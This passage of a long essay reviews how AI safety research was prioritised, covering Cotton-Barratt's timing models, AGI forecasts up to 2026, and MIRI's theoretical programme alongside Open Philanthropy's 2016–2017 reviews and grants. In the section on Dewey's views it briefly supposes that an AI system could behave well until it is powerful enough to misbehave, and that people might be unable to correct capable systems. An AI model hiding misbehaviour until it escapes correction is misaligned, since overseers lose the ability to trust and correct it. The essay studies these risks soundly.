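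The essay supports some kinds of early institutional work more than others. Ord counted political influence and committed advocates among the general-purpose resources worth building early, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. A detailed law for machines that nobody had yet designed would suffer from nearsightedness as badly as a theorem about them. On this reasoning, campaigners in 2014 should have built relationships in government instead of drafting rules.

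### Why scarce time makes each hour worth more

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this but thought it left out uncertainty about when AI would come. If AI came in 2060, many later researchers could work on the problem, but if it came in 2025, only people already working on it or about to start could help. One reader of Ord's essay had made a similar point in 2014, and Cotton-Barratt built a model around it.

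The model depends on an assumption about how work leads to success, which he had set out in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. If a problem requires an amount of work D, less work than D achieves nothing, and more adds nothing further. For a question such as how to write down human values, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. The simplest way to represent that ignorance is to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, so D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000.

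Let a be the lowest plausible value of D, b the highest, and x the total work that people do before they need the answer. The chance that x is enough is

ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a).

Success is therefore linear in the logarithm of total work, and every doubling of x adds the same amount. The gain from one more unit is the derivative of this expression:

1 ÷ (x × ln(b/a)).

Since ln(b/a) is fixed for a given problem, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x.

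Suppose the problem needs somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of the total work then adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If people do 100 researcher-years of work in total, one more adds about 0.14 percentage points. If they do 1,000, one more adds a tenth as much.

Here x includes all the work that people will do before the deadline, not only what they have done so far. In this model, an extra year of work is worth the same whether it comes first or last, because a researcher who starts early may solve the easy parts but leaves the harder ones to everyone else. Scenarios in which AI arrives early deserve extra attention because less total work will be done before the deadline.

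The assumption fails in some cases. If a problem includes a routine task that is known to take 1,000 units, the first 999 units achieve nothing. If a slow method is certain to work after 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point. Because the problem may also be impossible, the result has to be multiplied by the probability that it can be solved. Cotton-Barratt separately argued for logarithmic returns across a field with many problems, where researchers can work on the most promising ones first.

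### Two models and their inputs

Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios. In S, roughly human-level AI comes soon, within 20 years of 2015. In L it comes later, 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out the possibility that it takes even longer, since early work would then matter less. For either scenario X:

- p(X) is the probability that it happens.
- m(X) is the chance that one more unit of work solves the safety problem in it.
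- v(X) is the value of that unit, equal to p(X) × m(X).
- n(X) measures how relevant present work is to the scenario, allowing for nearsightedness.
- r(X) is all the relevant work that people will do before AI arrives.
- h(X) is the relevant work they have done so far.

His direct-value model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much work others do later. Logarithmic returns make m(X) proportional to n(X)/r(X), so

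v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially from what people have already done, raising h by 1% now also raises the final total by 1%, whenever AI comes. With logarithmic returns, a 1% rise in the total adds the same amount to the chance of success in either scenario. One unit is a larger percentage of a small h than of a large one, so

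v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The full versions in his appendix also include the ratio of the widths of the uncertainty about how hard each problem is, and the growth model includes the ratio of the two growth rates. He expected both ratios to be close to 1, so he dropped them. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates for the remaining terms.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
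|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | probability of early and late AI | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | total work before AI arrives | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that neither scenario was several orders of magnitude more important than the other, and that the models weakly supported giving more attention to early AI.

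He also had a psychological reason to think people were neglecting it. If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, then in most of the cases where it doesn't happen, the chance will later seem to have been almost zero. Few people will spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish. But he worried that the field would lose credibility if it seemed too sure of early AI and early AI then failed to arrive.

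### How far the answer depends on the estimates

Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct-value model gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12. Multiplying the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153. Work for early AI could then be worth anywhere from about an eighth as much as work for late AI to 153 times as much. These extremes may combine different people's answers, so perhaps nobody in the group believed either result. Even so, the range is wide enough to make the figure of 3.3 a weak basis for choosing a career. The claim that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude holds for the medians, but the highest result favors work for early AI by more than two orders of magnitude.

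Total work before AI arrives is the most uncertain input. If the other two inputs stay at their medians, the result favours early AI whenever r(L)/r(S) is above about 3, as it is in four of the five estimates. In the growth model, the result reverses when h(L)/h(S) passes 4.5, as it does in two of the five. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

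The assumption of logarithmic returns matters as much as any of the estimates. If the value of an extra unit of work were inversely proportional to the square root of total work, rather than to total work itself, the factor of 10 would become about 3.2 and the direct-value model would give 1.04, almost a tie. If returns did not diminish at all, the factor would disappear and the result would be 0.33, three to one in favour of late AI. Nobody had data on which curve describes safety research, though constant returns would be surprising.

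With the other medians fixed, the two kinds of work are equally valuable in the direct-value model if early AI has a 6% chance, assuming that AI arrives within 70 years. In the growth model, they are equally valuable at 25%. The researchers' median of 0.22 corresponds to 18%, so work for early AI is worth more in the direct-value model but less in the growth model. Anyone who put the chance above 25% should have favoured work for early AI on either model.

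That includes many of the experts whose forecasts Ord used. Someone whose 50% date was 2040 would probably have put the chance of AI by 2035 above 25%. So under Cotton-Barratt's models, the survey Ord cited in favour of waiting supports early work, at least for the scenario in which AI comes soon.

### The forecasts twelve years later

By late 2026, some well-placed people expected human-level AI much sooner than the 2014 experts had. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told an interviewer it could come in two or three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). In December 2025 he had thought it could be five to ten years away. His co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted AGI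 for 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction was right.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in answers from late 2024. The 2042 date falls between the two medians that Ord cited in 2014. However, the surveys used different questions and samples, and wording has large effects. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The surveys probably also underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, because they publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

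The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a median AGI arrival date of 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, if AGI comes before 2100. The expert median was 2050. Lee notes that the paper's definition of AGI requires AI to beat top professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost, a harder test than many company leaders seem to have in mind.

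Recent results favour the shorter forecasts, though they do not settle when AGI will arrive. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated its speed the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. These predictions covered particular abilities over a short period, and a forecaster can be right about those but wrong about AGI. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026), forecasts moved later in 2025 and sooner again in 2026.

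Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), argues that anyone facing such disagreement should spread their probabilities widely. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 63% chance of such AI by the end of the next US presidential term, in January 2033.

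Both of Cotton-Barratt's models favour work for early AI when the probability of AI before 2035 is 25%. Kokotajlo's forecast is far above that, and Ord's is probably above it too. A forecast with a median of 2050 could be above or below it, depending on how the probability is spread. The 2015 argument for preparing for early AI has therefore held up well, although the two models agreed only once early AI looked much more likely.

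Ord's 2014 advice is harder to judge. Nearsightedness was certainly severe, since researchers in 2014 could not have tested safety methods on the systems that now matter most. As Ord points out, language models and the transformer, the design behind them, did not exist even nine years before he wrote in 2026. But if AI comes around 2029, a movement that started in 2014 has only 15 years to grow. At 20% growth a year, one hour of work becomes about 15 hours in that time, compared with about a hundred over 25 years. Growth could still be the better investment, but much of its advantage depended on AI being 25 years away.

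Ord has since moved some way towards Cotton-Barratt's position. He now argues that direct work on AI safety and governance is worth more in 2026 than later, partly because fewer people are doing it now. He wants governments and academics to prepare much more for AI arriving early, but suspects that people already in the field may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. For example, he thinks the risk of finishing too late reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth, because he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years.

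He also rejects uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot ignore the danger just because it will probably stay quiet. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual among the mistakes about timelines. Waiting is therefore risky for a government, since the uncertainty about dates will probably last until it is too late to prepare.

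Newer models address the same question over much shorter periods. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies how to time safety research during a rapid rise in AI capabilities, when computing power, and increasingly AI labour, is the scarce resource. In its main example, doing the safety work early and serving customers less to make room for it comes within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested. This result comes from one scenario and assumes a particular curve of diminishing returns, so it has the same weakness as the 2015 models.

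### Looking back from the EA Forum

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, drew readers back to Ord's 2014 essay. He wanted to know whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly over the decade, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of its community. In a poll under the essay, he asked readers whether expanding the community would have been a better use of money and effort than some of the research.

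A user called Mjreard replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power that large problems demand, and that people had several times diverted energy and money from successful efforts to grow. Another user suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre based her answer on her view that people who expect AI soon have more influence on the debate than their arguments deserve. Ord's essay appeared in a year when 2040 was a typical forecast, so a reader who still thinks AI is far off has good reason to follow its advice.

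These replies are opinions, and none includes an estimate of what extra recruitment would have achieved. Ord offers some evidence that early growth can work. In 2009, he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to establish AI governance as a field, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these successes because he knew them well, and a fair test would also count the movements and fields that failed.

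The poll's wording also presents growth and research as alternatives, which implies that more of one means less of the other. That is often true of money but less clearly true of people. If research persuaded talented students that AI safety was a serious subject, as Ord's exceptions allow, less research in that decade might also have meant less growth.

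## 2012–2017: a theoretical programme and a funder's review of it

In 2012, two years before Ord advised people to postpone most research on specific risks, the charity evaluator GiveWell assessed an organisation that wanted to do such research, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, which began in 2000 and was renamed MIRI in 2013, hoped to ensure that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would have goals compatible with human values. Donors kept asking GiveWell about it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend it. He thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's own mission better than donating.

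### Karnofsky's objections, and what he took back

The institute wanted a theory that would show in advance that a machine's goals were safe. Karnofsky doubted that any such proof could be trusted. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an all-powerful machine, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument and found no flaw. He thought the definition of safety might be wrong or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

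He also thought the institute was preparing for the wrong kind of machine. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent makes the same sort of calculation and then carries out the best action itself. He expected that developers could build very capable AI as tools, which could then help people study safety. He thought the institute's focus on agents encouraged a more dangerous design, so he expected its work to increase the risk, if it had any effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had argued earlier that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky found that reply vague.

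His third objection resembles what Ord later called nearsightedness. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was over a 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He had doubts about the institute too. Few experts endorsed it, it rarely tested itself against measurable goals, and its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than theory. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected that argument, as did the institute's most prominent members, and suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund until they found something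 better. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing.

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and had changed his mind about the danger from advanced AI. Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explains that he had expected the relevant experts to have strong reasons for ignoring the danger. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, says that after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, people who worked on machine learning told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious. He expected those colleagues to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and was surprised by its warm reception. At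 a conference in early 2015, he heard none of the hidden counterarguments he had expected. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

He also lost most of his confidence in the distinction between tools and agents. He saw no machine-learning researchers using it to argue against Bostrom. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. He also insisted less on quick feedback, because the history of philanthropy included many successes that people had planned mainly by reasoning.

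These changes made him willing to fund work on the danger, but he remained sceptical that MIRI's theory was the right work.

### Four problems about ideal agents

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on highly reliable agent design, its programme for a formal theory of how an ideal agent reasons and decides. The researchers began with the best existing theories and looked for where they failed. The most important of these theories was AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. MIRI objected that AIXI, which no computer could run, was unsatisfactory even as an ideal. The work fell into four areas.

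The first concerns how a machine learns about a world that contains it. AIXI is separate from its environment and cannot represent the possibility that someone will unplug the computer it runs on. A real system is a physical part of its environment, so a theory of how it learns has to allow for that, and also for other intelligent agents that might simulate it to influence its beliefs.

In decision theory, problems arise when an agent's choice is linked to someone else's. Suppose two copies of one program must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so it recommends refusing, which gains 2 points if the other cooperates and 1 point if it doesn't. But the copies run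 the same code and will choose alike, so each gets 1 point instead of 3. Rice and Manheim (2022) report in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that MIRI worked almost entirely on a newer alternative, functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure that both copies follow.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what one knows. The rules of arithmetic determine whether the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7, but no computer will ever calculate that far. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has drawn every logical conclusion, so it allows only a probability of 0 or 1, whereas a sensible reasoner with limited time would say about one in ten.

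The last area, Vingean reflection, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A machine that designs a more capable successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would be just as capable itself. It therefore needs general grounds for trusting the successor. Löb's theorem makes these hard to find. Under the theorem, a consistent formal system can prove "if I can prove this claim, it is true" only for claims that it can already prove. A machine that relies on formal proof therefore can't approve a successor just because both use the same rules of inference.

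### What logical induction achieved

The programme's most admired result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. MIRI described it as a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before they can be proved or disproved.

The idea is to treat beliefs as prices in a market. Each day, every mathematical claim has a price between 0 and 1, which is the reasoner's probability that the claim is true. A share in the claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process proves more theorems each day.

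A trader is a computer program that trades at these prices. It is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if, across the outcomes consistent with everything proved so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible profits grow without limit. The reasoner's beliefs meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit them.

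Suppose a claim and its negation both cost 0.60. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of them will be worth 1, so the trader makes 0.20 whichever is true. If the trader could repeat this forever, it would make unlimited profit without risk. Beliefs that meet the criterion can therefore make an error of this size only a finite number of times.

The same argument works for the digits of pi. Suppose there is an endless series of claims, each stating that a certain distant digit is a 7, and their prices stay at 0.25. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient program can detect, about one claim in ten will be true. A trader that sells a share in each collects 0.25 and owes 0.10 on average. It can limit its losses by keeping its bets small until the proof process settles earlier ones. The prices must therefore approach 0.10, even though each claim is already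 either true or false.

Beliefs that meet the criterion can also assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. Suppose a simple program prints one theorem a day, with longer and longer proofs. If the theorems' prices stayed low, a trader could profit by buying every one. So the price of each day's new theorem must approach 1 as the sequence continues, perhaps long before anyone proves that theorem.

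Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such beliefs. It gives every efficient trader a limited budget and combines them all into a single trader. Each day, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

An engineer could do very little with this directly. The search is far too slow. The criterion also concerns only the long run. Beliefs would still satisfy it if someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, so it sets no limit on how wrong the reasoner may be on any particular day. It doesn't cover goals either, so a machine with excellent mathematical judgement could still pursue something terrible. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had collaborated with MIRI, thought that logical inductors have reliability problems like those of ordinary machine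 learning.

The 2016 result from Garrabrant's group provides a standard for good reasoning under logical uncertainty. Before then, it was unclear what such reasoning would mean, and the group showed that one demanding definition can be met.

### The case for theory as basic science

Even sympathetic outsiders found it hard to see how such results would make a real system safe. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent a long time trying to write down MIRI's argument before settling on a simple version. It starts from the premises that advanced AI will have a huge effect and that people may be unable to correct some systems once those systems are capable enough. Developers who lack a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason will make many design mistakes, and even minor mistakes could cause a catastrophe. They should therefore understand what they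 are building before they build it. Dewey compared MIRI's research with other basic science, such as the work of Faraday, Maxwell and Turing, which began with puzzles and led to discoveries that few could have predicted.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, accepted most of this summary but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He was worried about choices that look small early on but later make a system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special zero character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that copies text without checking its length can then write over neighbouring memory, which attackers exploit. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws more than forty years later.

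The analogy shows how an early choice can become hard to reverse. It gives less support to the idea that theorists can identify such a choice in advance, since programmers learned how much trouble this one would cause largely by using C. Soares did not expect safe AI to need perfect or fully proven code. He thought a careful team would most likely fail either because it couldn't build advanced AI at all or because it could see that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. Theory was meant to help with the second failure.

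Rice and Manheim later found that people had defended the programme with four different arguments. The most modest is that the research helps with some safety problems, though not necessarily more than other research would. A stronger argument is that nobody can align advanced AI while still so confused about what reasoning and agency are. MIRI calls removing this confusion "deconfusion", and it need not produce an exact theory. Supporters who make the third argument want an exact theory, so that developers can build at least one advanced system they fully understand. The most ambitious argument requires a theory that predicts the behaviour of any advanced system, including one built by people unfamiliar with MIRI.

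Every argument except the modest one includes the claim that alignment is impossible without this research. If that is true, the opportunity cost of theory is small, because experiments and other technical work could not succeed alone. Otherwise, the case for theory depends on how it compares with that other work. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the most ambitious argument, although some critics, apparently including Dewey, seemed to have it in mind. Part of the disagreement may therefore have been about a claim that MIRI never made.

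### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy examined the programme before making its first grant to MIRI. It asked for MIRI's best recent work and received five results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then discussed it all for a day.

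Most reviewers thought the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers' discussion left Open Philanthropy with the impression that the five results together matched what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought the student would be much more productive with supervision.

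The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy concluded that the programme had made limited progress and had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative.

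On that basis it declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. The staff felt they could have defended any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. They thought their own assessment might be wrong, because MIRI had worked on the subject for many years while few others had, and because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, was the most optimistic. They also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001.

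The review left out MIRI's work on decision theory, which was an obvious gap. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reflection. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it, but no outside reviewer did.

Soares thought the reviewers had looked for the wrong kind of achievement. He had warned Open Philanthropy that he saw only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would find one of the papers good on its own, and a 20% chance for another. The proof in the first paper had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was seeing that a reasoner needs both to respect logical connections between claims and to learn from statistical patterns about which claims turn out to be true. The obvious way to provide either ability ruled out the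 other, and recognising that conflict helped produce logical induction.

Cotton-Barratt, who had published models of timing a year earlier, called the assessment of progress quite unfair. He found it plausible that the output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics PhD students at Oxford, a higher standard than the assessment's wording suggested. He also thought it much easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one.

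A critic of MIRI replied that it could hardly have hoped for fairer reviewers. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so the critic thought that if they remained unconvinced, weak research was a better explanation than misunderstanding. Soares admitted that he had communicated badly. Dewey kept asking which particular failure each piece of theory would prevent, and Soares tried to answer, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. This explains some of the confusion, but the main difficulty remains that a funder needs some way to tell useful theory from useless theory.

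### Where MIRI's researchers would otherwise have gone

MIRI's opportunity cost depends heavily on what its researchers would have done without it. Open Philanthropy judged that funding MIRI would increase the number of people thinking carefully about AI safety, and would generally not draw them away from places where they could do more good, such as leading AI laboratories.

This was a judgement about likely careers, and nobody tracked what happened to the people MIRI didn't hire. It is plausible because MIRI's researchers were poor substitutes for the people the laboratories needed. Only one of them, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning, which Open Philanthropy counted against the research. Cotton-Barratt similarly noted that they often lacked the background for experimental safety work. The judgement is less secure for young recruits, who could still have learned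 machine learning, and for a much larger MIRI that recruited from a wider pool.

Garrabrant later estimated that MIRI had averaged about four researchers with public work on these foundations over roughly a decade. Even if all of them had been excellent experimenters, moving them to other safety work would have added about 40 researcher-years. That would have mattered in a tiny field, but it could not have created a large experimental programme.

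MIRI's reputation may have displaced more work than its hiring did. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had often communicated in ways that made mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid safety work for fear of being associated with MIRI. If even a few established scientists stayed away for that reason, the loss could have exceeded any caused by hiring, though nobody measured this either.

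The grant could also displace other donations. In autumn 2016, with four days left in its fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was perhaps 35–60% of what he had expected based on earlier years. He worried that donors were leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or thought that Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less. The critical review may instead have put them off. If a $500,000 grant leads other donors to withhold $300,000, MIRI has only $200,000 more to spend, and those donors have $300,000 for something else.

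Cotton-Barratt thought that machine-learning safety had plenty of money in 2016 but too few suitable people, while MIRI could hire if it had more money. He estimated, with great uncertainty, that this made MIRI five to twenty times more attractive to someone allocating money than to someone allocating labour. A donor could therefore reasonably support MIRI while advising a talented programmer to work elsewhere.

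All these comparisons were with other technical research. Open Philanthropy did not estimate what the same $500,000 might have achieved in law or public advocacy, so its finding on displacement does not cover those alternatives.

### From 20% to 10%

In 2017 Dewey published his own reasons for doubting highly reliable agent design, with rough probabilities. If the theory became highly mature and people did relatively little other alignment research, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. He lowered his estimate to about 10% after allowing for the other research he expected, and thought this lower figure should guide funding. He apparently expected other methods to be enough in about half the cases where mature theory would have helped.

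Both figures assume that the theory matures. A funder also has to ask how likely that is and how much a grant raises the chance. With a hypothetical 20% chance of maturing in time, the chance that the theory would both mature and help would be 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory, and that developers would need some description of an advanced system that made them confident it was aligned. He doubted that a complete set of axioms would provide one. He had found no case where such a description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He thought modern neural networks were very hard to relate to axioms, and that approximations simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

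Dewey also counted the lack of support among AI researchers against the programme. This seems to conflict with Karnofsky's conclusion a year earlier that expert silence had misled him about the danger, but Dewey had several reasons for treating the two cases differently. The technical advisers took the danger seriously and still found this approach unpromising. The outside reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, so they had not dismissed them unread. Other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values, had attracted prominent researchers.

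He acknowledged one counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought so, yet it had few advocates in the profession. He attributed this to social barriers and poor communication. Something similar could have been true of MIRI's other work, but he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and been impressed.

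The fall from 20% to 10% came from an alternative that Dewey called learning to reason from humans, based largely on Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. The system would not need to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a rough understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. It could also check with people when it was unsure. Dewey was about 75% confident that this research was more promising than MIRI's theory. He expected some important failures to show up in earlier, weaker systems, though he accepted that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave.

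Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the theory. MIRI's staff had a good record on AI risk, and he thought it would be wrong to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect the theory, so if it turned out to matter, a grant would make a real difference. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while other safety projects tended to need a lot of staff time too. But he expected most of the value of his funding to come from drawing more skilled people into the field, and funding theory that few AI researchers liked was a poor way to do that. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether its approach could work, and he was ambivalent about helping it grow.

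### Replies to Dewey

Soares thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful. It had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that researchers already had. He thought the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, since people use them to choose suitable methods and check their progress. He hoped that a good account of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way. These precedents show that theory can be extremely useful, but they are a few successes among a much larger number of theories, most of them now forgotten.

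Sotala, co-author of the 2013 survey of responses to AGI risk, suggested a more modest precedent: temporal logic. When several processes change the same data at once, they can corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it", and check that their designs meet them. The logic leaves out speed, memory and much else. A theory of agents might likewise describe only part of an AI system and still be valuable. This answers the objection that no set of axioms could describe a whole neural network, but someone would still have to connect the axioms to the relevant part of the network.

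Garrabrant later said that MIRI had studied agents based on formal proof because researchers could prove things about them and hoped to learn about agents in general, not because MIRI expected AI to resemble them. This leaves Dewey's question open, since the lessons still have to carry over to very different machines.

One reader objected that Christiano's approach, the alternative Dewey favoured, might look better only because fewer people had examined it, and that Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. The same reader noted that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured its methods, and that two of them also worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had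 funded. The concern about bias is fair, although Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the organisation.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, questioned whether outside judgement was a good guide in such a young field. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, she argued that researchers in a new science do not yet agree on what good work looks like, so funders should give varied researchers secure support and let them follow their own sense of what is promising. She accepted that this might make the typical researcher less productive, but thought it would help the few whose work matters most. Her argument supports making a range of small bets, but on its own it gives no reason to prefer MIRI to another unconventional group.

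### The larger grant of October 2017

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records the funder's second grant, of $3.75 million over three years. The annual rate was $1.25 million, two and a half times that of the 2016 grant and close to the rate that Open Philanthropy had refused to pay the year before.

One stated reason for the grant, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), was that Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of the logical induction work from a machine-learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was trusted by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research.

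The result that outside reviewers had missed in 2016 helped change the decision a year later. One sceptic had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. The sceptic lost, and Shulman had him pay the money to MIRI.

One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence for spending millions of dollars, though the review counted for more because Open Philanthropy had looked for such a person and found none. The review is also better evidence of the research's quality than of its relevance. Dewey's main doubt was whether this kind of theory would ever apply to systems built by machine learning, and even an excellent theorem about ideal reasoners might not address that doubt.

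Open Philanthropy was willing to consider giving more but, MIRI reported, did not want to provide over half of MIRI's funding. In February 2019 it granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, 2019). In late 2020, around the time the three-year grant ran out, MIRI gave a discouraging assessment of a second research programme, and it later turned to policy.

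## 2017–2022: experiments on trained models overtake theory

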